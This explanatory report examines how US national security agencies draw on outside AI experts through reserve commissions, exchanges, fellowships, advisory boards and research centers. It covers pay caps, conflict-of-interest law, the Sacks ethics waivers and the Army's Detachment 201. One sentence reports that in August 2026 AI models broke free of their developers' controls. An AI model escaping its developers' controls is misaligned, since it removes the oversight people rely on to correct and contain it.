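# How outside technical experts are brought into national security decisions about AI

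## Why do defense and intelligence agencies need AI experts from outside?

American defense and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyze surveillance data, plan operations, predict equipment failures and manage personnel. Private companies build most of the advanced systems, and most of the people who understand them in detail work for companies, universities or research centers. The agencies therefore bring in outside experts by commissioning technology executives as reserve officers, exchanging staff with companies and universities, hiring fellows for a year or two, convening advisory boards, and funding research centers that work for government sponsors. There is limited evidence about which of these routes changes what an agency does.

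The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, a secondary title that becomes its legal name only if Congress acts. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. The new name followed a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage and does not mark a technical milestone, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

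### The decisions at stake

An agency that buys an AI model has to decide what to ask for. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as shown by records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to carry out. The government needs someone who knows which requests to measure it on, and what else changes in a model when its maker trains it not to refuse. Changing suppliers takes similar judgment. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off the models of Anthropic, another leading developer, by October.

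The next step should be testing. In June 2026 the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI for the whole national security apparatus. It gave defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI systems, and it called for a plan that includes a dedicated test range. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been fielding AI quickly. On August 31 it added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to an internal portal that already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

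Agencies also write the rules for their own use of AI. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and told it to review the policy every year. Specialists disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* while arguing for a narrower update. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on what its software does between a sensor reading and a shot, and that engineering question has to be answered before the legal one.

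Export control decisions fall mostly to the Commerce Department. Its officials license sales of advanced AI chips abroad, including to China, and have to estimate how much a given chip would add to a rival's capability. The June memorandum contains no export provision, but it directs agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer capability abroad without any shipment to license, so an official who understands only chips will miss part of the problem.

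Officials have the least time to think during an incident. In August 2026, after AI models had broken free of their developers' controls, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". The companies giving advice were also pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts going.

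### Why the expertise sits outside

The obvious reason is that federal pay is capped. Most white-collar civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, whose top rate in 2026 is $197,200. Senior executives and senior scientists can earn up to $228,000 in basic pay, and their total pay, including bonuses, may not exceed the vice president's salary of $292,300, according to *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. Outsiders hired by the day are paid no better. *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) from NIST, a federal standards and measurement agency, lists rates from about $349 to $630 a day.

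Anthropic's compensation cost averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, according to prospectus figures cited by Kabir (2026) in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. At that rate, an average employee costs the company more in three months than the best-paid career official may receive in a year. Anthropic's 5,300 employees also held stock worth an estimated $232 billion at the price of its November share offering, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

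These averages come from one exceptionally valuable company, and early hires, at least 400 of whom hold $100 million or more, pull them up. University researchers earn far less. But the averages cover the people a defense agency would most like to consult about the newest models.

The government has some room to pay more. According to ModernAction's summary, *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), OPM changed its rules in August 2026 so that pay for posts it deems critical can normally reach level I of the Executive Schedule, and its director can approve higher rates in writing. Level I is $253,100 in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). That helps recruit a professor but hardly helps recruit an engineer at a leading laboratory. For somebody who already holds $44 million in shares, the salary may matter less than the shares. Fore reported that Anthropic's non-founder employees could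 sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. An employee who joined the Pentagon between those dates would still own most of their stake in a company whose products the department buys or bans, and ethics law would limit what they could work on.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which reported in 2021, considered pay a lesser obstacle than the perception, "and too often the reality", that technologists in government struggle to do meaningful work with modern tools. Its chapter *Technical Talent in Government* makes this argument. Part of the problem is access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and to the computing power they need. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before, according to Stanford figures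 in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The people who train a model see failed runs and odd behavior that customers don't see in the finished product. Officials can also get the finished product late. In June, the White House told agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the national security workforce.

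Agencies are short of AI experts, not money for AI systems. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included $58.5 billion for AI-related defense investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). O'Brien, Williams and colleagues concluded in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that federal teams with AI security skills are often capable but small and overextended. The Pentagon's own AI office also went through what the trade publication MeriTalk called "a wave of departures" in 2025.

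For its 2026 audit, GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Defense Department, and officials at all five said limited access to technical experts was an obstacle to buying AI. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write the criteria for choosing between vendors. At the agency that defends civilian federal networks, a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity specialists delayed a purchase of software to detect intrusions. A senior official at the government's central purchasing agency compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned against committing to the next AltaVista, which lost out to Google. Agencies want experts to help them judge in advance which products will last.

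### Can the Defense Department identify its own AI workforce?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department normally defines a workforce, then tags the people and positions in its personnel databases so that it can count them and forecast what it will need. For AI, it had written five standard job descriptions, called work roles, but had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps, including the tagging, or set a timeline for them.

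When the department's AI center interviewed 16 of its organizations in 2021, 11 said they had not begun an AI workforce strategy, partly because nobody had defined the workforce, according to GAO's full audit. The center also surveyed civilians who said they did AI work. Of the 93 who answered, about a quarter were operations researchers and a few were meteorologists. The sample was too small to generalize from, but it suggests why searching by job title fails to identify people who do AI work.

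GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility, set a timeline, and align its personnel plans with its strategy. The department answered in August 2024 that it would tag the work roles by September 2026, if it received additional funding, and finish its work on assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. GAO lists all three recommendations as open, with the third partially addressed. Its latest entries, from September 2025, include no further information from the department, and there is no public sign that the problem has been solved.

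The inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) also found that the office's AI policy and its plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy were both overdue. In June 2026 the inspector general announced a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to check which recommendations from that and four other reviews remained open. An agency will have trouble identifying the outside expertise it needs if it cannot count the experts it already has.

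### The case for building instead of borrowing

Another option is for the government to hire and train its own experts, as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended in 2021. NSCAI argued that agencies that rely solely on contractors for digital skills eventually understand the technology too poorly to buy it well without the contractors' help. It proposed specialist corps inside the agencies, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps, and a degree-granting academy for government technologists. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2026 that heavy use of contractors can also erode institutional knowledge and put private firms in charge of work that only officials should do.

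Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made the argument again in June 2026. The White House had just ordered work to begin on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts agencies could call on when needed. In ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, Jacqueline Viteznik objected that the reserve had no funding of its own and no law to keep it in place after the administration ended. She proposed an AI career track in every military service, pay exempt from federal caps, and scholarships in return for service.

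Both NSCAI and ARI also support borrowing outside experts, however. NSCAI proposed a part-time civilian reserve whose members would serve at least 38 days a year, and ARI wants Congress to write a reserve of experts with security clearances into law. The disagreement is over how much to rely on borrowed experts and how much on permanent staff. The best reason to build permanent staff first is that an agency with no experts of its own cannot tell good advice from a sales pitch. The best reason not to wait is that a new academy would take years to produce graduates, while leading models change within months, and a permanent employee's knowledge of them becomes outdated unless the job includes working with them. The need for current knowledge seems decisive for questions about the newest systems. It matters much less for contracts, testing and the upkeep of systems already in use, where knowing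 the agency counts for at least as much.

### The five channels

The routes differ in who pays the expert and how much authority the expert has. The entries below describe the usual arrangement, and each has exceptions.

| Channel | Who pays the expert | How long they serve | Advise or decide | Classified material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve commissions | The military for days on duty; a civilian employer otherwise | Part-time, often for years | Mostly advise, though an officer can hold command | Yes, with a clearance |
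| Temporary exchanges | Usually the home employer; the agency may reimburse a university | Months to two years, sometimes longer | Company staff advise and assist; university staff can take on an agency post | Yes, with a clearance |
| Fellowships and fixed-term appointments | Usually the agency, sometimes a foundation | Commonly one or two years | Can decide, within the powers of the post | If the post requires it and the clearance arrives |
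| Advisory boards | Often nobody; otherwise the agency, by the day | A few meetings a year over a fixed term | Advise only | On some boards, in closed sessions |
| Federally funded research centers | The center, from its government contract | Often a whole career | Advise, test and build; officials decide | Yes, routinely |

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a privately run organization that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement and may not compete with ordinary contractors. University staff usually join agencies through an IPA assignment, a temporary posting under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The act also covers staff from state and local governments, research centers and eligible nonprofits.

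### Three tests, and why influence is hard to show

A channel for outside advice can be judged on influence, conflicts of interest and retention. It has influence if an observer can trace a specific decision to the advice and the decision would probably have been different without it. Access, meetings and praise do not count. Conflicts of interest cover the expert's financial and career ties and how the agency handles them. Retention means that the agency keeps either the expert or knowledge that colleagues can use. Agencies are starting from a weak position on retention. GAO found in 2026 that the Defense Department and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change that.

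Influence is the hardest of the three to establish because much of the advice and many of the decisions are secret. The June memorandum, for example, called for a classified annex. Sometimes even the decision-maker's name is not public. In November 2026, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and battlefield awareness, and the Super Intelligence Office's website listed only two of its leaders.

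Advisers also tend to agree with one another, so several can claim to have influenced the same decision, and it is hard to tell which of them did. The commission proposed a civilian reserve of technologists in 2021, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a reserve corps of AI experts in 2025, and the White House ordered a reserve in June 2026. The order may have followed either proposal, both, or neither.

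Agencies describe their own programs as successes. On its AI office's website, the Department of War credited one project with "turning intel into weapons in hours, not years". That description doesn't show whether an outsider changed the project or whether the project met its goal. Records made for other purposes, such as audits, budget documents and the contract papers that The Intercept had to sue for, are more useful because the people who wrote them had no reason to flatter an adviser.

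## Which conflict-of-interest rules bind an outside expert?

Outside experts on AI often own shares in an AI company or expect to return to one. American law handles these conflicts of interest mainly through five criminal statutes, which the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), the agency that oversees executive branch ethics rules, interprets in regulations. The statutes bind people the government appoints, even if they are unpaid, but not a company's employee who comes to a meeting to speak for the company.

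### The five statutes

The most important rule is section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. It bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of an official's spouse, minor child, business partner or employer, or of any organization negotiating with the official about a job. The law therefore treats an engineer who still works for an AI company as having a financial interest in it, even if the engineer owns no stock. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is willful.

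Giving advice on a matter can count as taking part in it, according to OGE's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). An adviser therefore can't avoid the conflict-of-interest ban just by having someone else sign the decision. The rules do permit peripheral help. In one of OGE's examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire. Anyone with a closer role must stay out of the matter (recusal) unless an exemption or waiver applies.

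Section 209 bars outside pay for government work, so an AI company can't top up an official's salary. Sections 203 and 205 bar officials from representing others before the government. Section 205 applies even when the representation is unpaid, and section 203 also bars an official from sharing the fee when a colleague does the representing.

Section 207 applies after the expert leaves. Former officials may never contact the government on someone else's behalf about a specific contract or case they worked on. The ban lasts two years for contracts or cases that were only under their authority during their last year. Senior officials may not lobby their old department about anything for one year. An engineer can still return to an AI company and work on the same contract without contacting the government about it. However, a separate procurement law bars people who held key roles in awarding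 a large contract from accepting pay from the winning company for a year.

Congress wrote lighter rules for temporary help. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines a special government employee as someone the government appoints to temporary duties for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Section 208 applies to special government employees in full, but Section 209 doesn't apply, so a company can keep paying them. Sections 203 and 205 cover only matters involving specific parties, and only if the employee has worked on the matter or if it is pending in their agency and they have served more than 60 days in a year.

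### What counts as a "particular matter"

Section 208 covers only a "particular matter", meaning a decision or discussion focused on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable class of them. Contracts and investigations are the clearest cases because they have named parties. A rule for a whole class also counts, and lawyers call it a particular matter "of general applicability". One example in the Code of Federal Regulations is a regulation that applies only to companies operating meat packing plants. A safety rule for every employer in the country is too broad to count, so officials may work on it regardless of what they own.

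A subject can become a particular matter as the discussion gets more specific. In OGE's examples, planning the American response to the invasion of an ally is not a particular matter, but deciding whether to seize a specific oil tanker is. In AI, choosing a model supplier clearly involves specific parties, while a department-wide AI strategy is probably too broad. Rules for frontier models are harder to classify. They may name no company and still affect only a handful, so they look more like the meat packing regulation, which is a particular matter, than the rule for all employers, which is not.

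The matter must also have a "direct and predictable" effect on the expert's interest, though the size of the gain or loss doesn't matter. OGE gives the example of an environmental engineer who will draw a fixed pension of $500 a month from a large waste company. The engineer may inspect the company because nothing suggests that the inspections will affect its ability to pay the pension, though a separate rule on impartiality might still be a reason to step aside. Unlike the pension, shares in an AI company have no fixed value, and a large government contract can raise their price.

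### Small holdings, disclosure and waivers

Officials can work on a matter despite having some small investments in the companies it affects. In a matter with specific parties, they may own up to $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies involved. OGE raised that limit from $5,000 (Federal Register, 2002), and it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2026. For a rule that affects a class of companies, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all of them together. Funds that concentrate on one industry have a $50,000 limit, and diversified mutual funds have none.

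These exemptions are of little use to people from the leading AI companies. The average Anthropic employee's stake is about $44 million, nearly 3,000 times the limit for a contract decision. Shares in a private start-up don't qualify at any value, because the exemptions for securities cover only those that are publicly traded, as guidance from the Office of Government Ethics confirms.

Most part-time experts disclose their assets, but not what the assets are worth, on a confidential form that goes to the agency's ethics officials. The public therefore can't check these experts' holdings for conflicts. People in senior posts, including generals and admirals, file a public report that gives values in broad ranges, though a senior appointee who works 60 days or less in a year generally doesn't have to file one.

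An agency can also waive section 208 in two ways. Any official can receive an individual waiver if the person responsible for the appointment decides, in writing and in advance, that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Agencies consider the interest's value relative to the official's total wealth, the sensitivity of the matter, and the importance of the official's role. A special government employee on a federal advisory committee can instead receive a waiver if the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict. This waiver is easier to justify for a large shareholder, because the agency doesn't have to find that the interest is small. The agency should consult OGE about either waiver where practicable, but it makes the decision itself. It must release the waiver to anyone who asks.

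### How an expert's status changes the rules

A reserve officer's status under the conflict-of-interest statutes in the U.S. Code depends on the type and length of duty. A reservist on active duty solely for training is a special government employee. One who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended duty is treated as a regular officer, while one serving involuntarily remains a special government employee however long the duty lasts. The Office of Government Ethics' summary *U.S. v. Baird, 29 F.3d 647 (D.C. Cir. 1994)* (1994) describes a case in which a federal appeals court applied the 130-day limit to a reservist. If a technology executive became a regular officer under this rule, the executive's company could no longer pay for the military work unless the duty was part of a contingency operation. Section 208 binds the officer in every case, and its application became contentious after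 the Army commissioned technology executives.

On an IPA assignment, the home institution may keep paying the expert, but the conflict-of-interest statutes apply to the expert as they do to an agency employee. The institution's financial interests count as the expert's own, though an exemption lets people on leave from a university work on policies that affect the university only as one of many. Similarly, in the Public-Private Talent Exchange, the Defense Department's program for swapping staff with companies, the company pays its visiting employee but the department's ethics rules apply. The visitor may not see trade secrets or other nonpublic information of commercial value to the company.

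Section 209 prevents a nonprofit from simply paying the salary of a regular government employee. The nonprofit can support a fellow through an IPA assignment, as a special government employee, or in a post with no government salary. If it employs the fellow, section 208 covers the nonprofit's interests but doesn't automatically cover those of its donors, even donors with a stake in AI policy.

An outside member of an advisory board who is chosen for expertise is normally a special government employee and has to disclose financial interests. A member chosen to represent an industry isn't a government employee, so the five statutes and the disclosure rules don't apply. The reasoning is that everyone involved knows whose interests a representative is there to promote. That makes sense for a chipmakers' spokesperson, but it would be a poor reason to exempt someone the agency wants for independent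 judgment.

Staff of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) aren't federal employees either, so section 208 doesn't bind them. Procurement rules and the center's agreement with its sponsor require the center to be independent and free of conflicts that could bias its work. When its employees help an agency with a purchase, the center generally has to collect information about their personal interests and keep anyone with a conflict off the job. A breach is a contract problem for the center and can get the employee fired, whereas a federal official might be prosecuted.

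### An engineer with $2 million in shares

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has $2 million in unvested shares, which the engineer will receive only by staying at the company. The Pentagon asks the engineer for advice on choosing a model supplier, and the engineer's company is bidding. The Pentagon also wants help with a testing rule that will apply only to developers of frontier models.

| Channel | May the engineer advise on the supplier? | May the engineer advise on the testing rule? | Who sees the holding? |
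|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve commission | Only with an individual waiver | Only with an individual waiver | Military ethics officials, and the public if the officer is a general or admiral |
| Temporary exchange | Only with an individual waiver | Only with an individual waiver | The department's ethics officials, and the public if the post is senior |
| Fellowship or fixed-term post | Only with an individual waiver while the shares remain | Only with an individual waiver while the shares remain | The agency's ethics officials, and the public if the post is senior |
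| Advisory board, as an expert | Only with an individual or committee waiver | Only with an individual or committee waiver | The agency's ethics officials |
| Advisory board, as an industry representative | Section 208 doesn't apply, but procurement rules restrict access to bids | Yes | Nobody, under the ethics statutes |
| FFRDC | Only if the center and contracting officials can manage the conflict | Depends on the center's rules | The center, and its sponsor if there is a conflict to report |

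The usual remedy would be to sell the shares, but the engineer can't sell shares that haven't vested. The engineer could resign and forfeit them, which would remove the financial interest but probably not the whole problem. The impartiality rule in the eCFR's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* generally keeps officials out of matters in which an employer from the past year is a party, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Unless the agency authorizes an exception, an engineer on a one-year fellowship could forfeit $2 million and still be unable to work on the contract all year.

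The company could instead let the shares vest early, before the engineer enters government. If it did so specially for that engineer, after learning about the government job, the payment could trigger a two-year recusal from matters in which the company is a party. If it kept giving the engineer shares during a regular government appointment, it might breach section 209 by paying for government work.

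An individual waiver for the supplier decision would be hard to defend. Two million dollars is probably a large part of the engineer's wealth, and the advice could directly affect which company wins. A committee waiver is legally possible, but the agency would have to explain why it needed a bidder's shareholder when other engineers could do the job. Most boards have no role in choosing individual suppliers anyway.

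An agency has more discretion with the testing rule, because the rule affects several companies, including the engineer's, and an official could plausibly conclude that the effect on each company's value is modest. But the engineer's $2 million in stock is 80 times the $25,000 exemption limit for a single company. Another exemption lets special government employees on advisory committees work on rules that affect their employer as part of a class. It covers the interest that comes from having the job but not stock in the employer, so the engineer would still need a waiver.

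A testing policy that covers every kind of AI the department uses, from maintenance software to image recognition, may be too broad to count as a particular matter. If so, the engineer could advise on it through any of the five channels without a waiver under section 208. But an engineer who owns part of an AI company might still prefer tests that its models already pass. The discussion could also narrow during a meeting, from how to measure reliability in general to which models are reliable enough to buy, and the engineer would then have to leave.

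### David Sacks at the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 as a special government employee, while remaining a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures. That May, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Office of Government Ethics about press reports that the White House had scaled the role back because Sacks didn't want to leave the firm or become a full-time official. Sacks had said that he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge".

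On March 5, 2025, the White House gave Sacks an individual waiver for cryptocurrency. It covered "particular matters of general applicability" concerning the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. He could therefore help write rules for the industry, but the waiver's wording wouldn't let him help choose a particular crypto company for a contract. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own. The White House acknowledged that he could still affect the value of his remaining holdings, but reasoned that his stakes in private crypto companies were less than 3.8% of his investment assets.

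This reasoning favors the rich. The engineer would need about $53 million in investments for the $2 million to be an equally small share. The public also couldn't check the percentage, because Sacks's financial disclosure was confidential. Warren asked OGE to seek his consent to publish it, and asked whether OGE had supported the waiver. The president had recently fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director. The waiver memo recorded only that OGE had been consulted and that the decision belonged to the White House.

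A second waiver in 2025 covered AI. Sacks sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". That comparison would also apply to careful waivers, because every valid waiver permits something that would otherwise be a crime. Clark's more serious complaint was that the White House hadn't done a rigorous, objective analysis of his interests.

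Sacks replied that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars at a substantial cost to himself, and that OGE had approved the waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. Selling those assets addressed concerns about them, but not about the ones he kept, and the March memo described a smaller role for OGE than he did. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, defended Sacks as sharper and "more necessary" than ever, but Sacks could be valuable to the government whether or not he had a conflict.

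His status also depended on how many days he worked. In a September letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025), eight members of Congress calculated that he would have reached his 130th day on July 25 if he had worked every business day. His firm said he was splitting his weeks to stay under the 130-day limit, and the White House said it counted only days he did government work. Under OGE's guidance, any day with more than trivial work counts, including work done from California. Nobody published the total, so the lawmakers' calculation gave reason to check his days but did not show that he had exceeded the limit.

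Critics can also point to a December 2025 order in which the president told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Michigan Public reported that Sacks had helped shape the order and that OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it. Sacks's first few attempts to push the idea had failed. His persistence may have changed the outcome, but the companies wanted the same thing, so the order is weak evidence that his advice mattered and even weaker evidence that his investments did. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed the policy, said he worried more about Sacks's judgment than about his conflicts of interest.

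Sacks's term as a special government employee ended in March 2026, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Outside experts on such councils normally serve as special government employees. If Sacks does, section 208 still applies to him and he is eligible for the committee waiver. His firm's investments include the defense contractor Anduril, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

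### Do strict rules keep out the people with current knowledge?

Conflict-of-interest rules probably keep some experts out of government. David Sacks negotiated his role around his investments, and an engineer with unvested shares has fewer options than he did. However, no good count exists of the experts who turn down government work for this reason, and many would also be put off by the pay or the wait for a clearance, so section 208 can't be blamed for every empty post.

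How much an agency loses by excluding an expert with a conflict of interest depends on the decision. An agency choosing a supplier loses little by excluding a bidder's shareholder, because the company can describe its own model in the bid. The agency still needs someone to check that description, but a university researcher or a research center's engineer may do that well enough. The case for waivers is stronger when an agency is deciding how to test new systems, because people at the companies that build them have seen failures that outsiders haven't, and sometimes no independent expert has comparable experience.

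Looser rules would let the government consult more experts with ties to companies, but they would also let those companies influence what the government regards as a good product. A testing standard can be worth more to a company than a single contract because it affects every later purchase, yet the law is strictest about the contract. That makes sense for preventing obvious self-dealing, but it works less well for AI, where a few companies make the leading models and a broad policy can predictably benefit some of them.

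Strict rules for appointees can also push agencies toward advisers who don't have to disclose their personal finances. An executive from one of the companies that advised the White House in August 2026 could give advice as a company representative without filing a disclosure form. An appointed engineer who owned shares in such a company and gave the same advice would have to disclose them and might need a waiver. For advice on testing policy, an agency would often do better to appoint the engineer with a narrow, published waiver and ask someone with no stake in the industry to review the advice.

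## What have technology executives in military reserve units contributed?

In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. It did so by direct commission, which armed forces often use to appoint doctors, chaplains and veterinarians as officers for their professional skills, without making them start at the lowest officer rank. The Army says the executives have influenced its work on munitions, industrial investment and drones, but it hasn't identified a decision that would have been different without them.

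### How the executives became officers

The defense secretary's office suggested the idea to the military services around the end of 2023, and the Army volunteered to run a pilot, according to Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually* (2025). The Army didn't hold an open competition for the first four places. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, held one and helped recruit the other three, according to a Wired article cited by Defense One. The Army then opened a website where anyone could apply.

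According to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), the law lets the military commission civilians directly at ranks up to colonel, but a colonel needs Senate confirmation. Lieutenant colonel was therefore the highest rank the Army could offer without a Senate vote. Most officers take more than a decade to reach that rank, but in the Pentagon it is often the minimum for being included in meetings.

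Three more executives joined in June 2026. By then the Army had cut the time to commission a civilian expert from more than 18 months to about six, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

| Officer | Commissioned | Job at the time | Change since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir | None reported |
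| Andrew Bosworth | June 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta | None reported |
| Kevin Weil | June 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Left OpenAI and launched Warp Sciences |
| Bob McGrew | June 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founded Arda |
| Dane Knecht | June 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | None reported |
| Sam Pullara | June 2026 | Managing director and chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | None reported |
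| Serkan Piantino | June 2026 | Formerly at Reddit and Facebook; the Army named no current employer | None reported |

Weil left OpenAI in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). His new company has raised $215 million to build an automated laboratory for drug chemistry, according to Stanciuc's *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (2026). He also joined the board of Stoke Space, a start-up building reusable rockets, according to Raptor Group's *Former OpenAI exec Kevin Weil is now on the board of*. McGrew's company, Arda, develops AI for manufacturing. It was seeking $70 million from investors, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Research Chief Aims to Bring AI to Manufacturing*. When the Army announced the second group in June, it still described McGrew only as an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab.

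These moves change which subjects could pose a conflict of interest. For example, manufacturing AI could be useful in munitions plants, and the unit has advised on munitions production. An ethics review from June 2025 would not have covered McGrew's stake in Arda or Weil's seat at Stoke Space.

### Training, hours and pay

Reports differ on what training the first group received. Military.com reported in June 2025 that they would take a two-week course, partly online and partly at Fort Benning in Georgia. A month later, Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (2025) described a four-week program and said reservists in their category had to pass a fitness exam. Army Technology wrote that they would reportedly skip both the fitness test and the usual six-week course for directly commissioned officers. An August 2025 press report, copied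 in The Million Dollar Way's *Detachment 201* (2025), said they had since undergone basic training. But *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) said members don't go through even the version of boot camp that military doctors and chaplains do. They evidently had some training, but probably much less than other new officers get.

The expected hours also appear to have fallen. Army spokesman Steve Warren first said the executives would serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year, like other reservists. That comes to about 38 days. Baker reported that by June 2026 the stated minimum was 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and members could work remotely. Some may serve more than the minimum, but the Army hasn't published their hours.

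Military.com estimated that a new part-time lieutenant colonel would earn roughly $10,000 a year, and Sankar pledged to give his pay to a charity for soldiers. He had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024. A reserve commission therefore avoids the problem of federal pay caps but leaves the expert's financial ties to the company in place.

### The Army's claims of influence

The Army commissioned the executives before it had decided what they would do. Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'* (2025) quotes Army spokesman Dave Butler, who said on the day of the first ceremony that they would work on "broader conceptual things like talent management", meaning how the Army recruits and trains people with technical skills. Early press reports collected in The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* added teaching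 soldiers to use AI systems, using health data to improve fitness, and advising on purchases of commercial technology. In July an Army official told Defense One that "there isn't an answer yet" about which projects they would work on. The official expected each member to work out individually how to organize the work and who would supervise it.

A year later the Army said that the first group's work had "influenced key initiatives". It listed data analysis of the munitions supply chain, investment in the organic industrial base (the government's own arsenals, depots and ammunition plants), and basic strategies for autonomous systems and for defense against drones. The list doesn't include any specific result of the executives' work, such as a change of supplier, a new production line, money for a particular plant, or a part of the drone strategy that they wrote or changed. When a reporter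 asked what the unit had done, a spokesperson repeated the list, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026).

The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, had given more detail in a January interview with the same outlet. He said the executives had embedded with units, in uniform, and had helped with three projects. The first was working out how to place software developers in operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, which the Army uses to try out new technology. The second was identifying critical munitions supply chains where manufacturing could be faster, and the third was adapting commercial self-driving technology to robots in the air and at sea.

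The placement of developers comes closest to a decision, because Miller named a division and a change in how it works. An outsider could in principle check whether and when developers arrived and what they built. But Miller didn't say who had proposed the idea or whether the Army would have done it anyway. The Army had been training soldiers as developers at its Software Factory in Austin since 2021, so it already had people to send and a reason to send them. The executives may have made a real contribution by improving the plan or persuading a reluctant general to adopt it, but there is no record of either.

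Miller says the munitions work was meant to shorten manufacturing cycles, but he doesn't give the length of any cycle before or after. He names no robot or program when describing the autonomy work. Neither the members of the first group nor the 4th Infantry Division appears to have published an account of what the group did. The newer officers' public remarks date from their commissioning and are about why they joined. An Army spokesman, Orlandon Howard, told Baker that the members held brainstorming sessions with senior leaders and advised teams directly on "technical system changes", but she still found their daily duties unclear.

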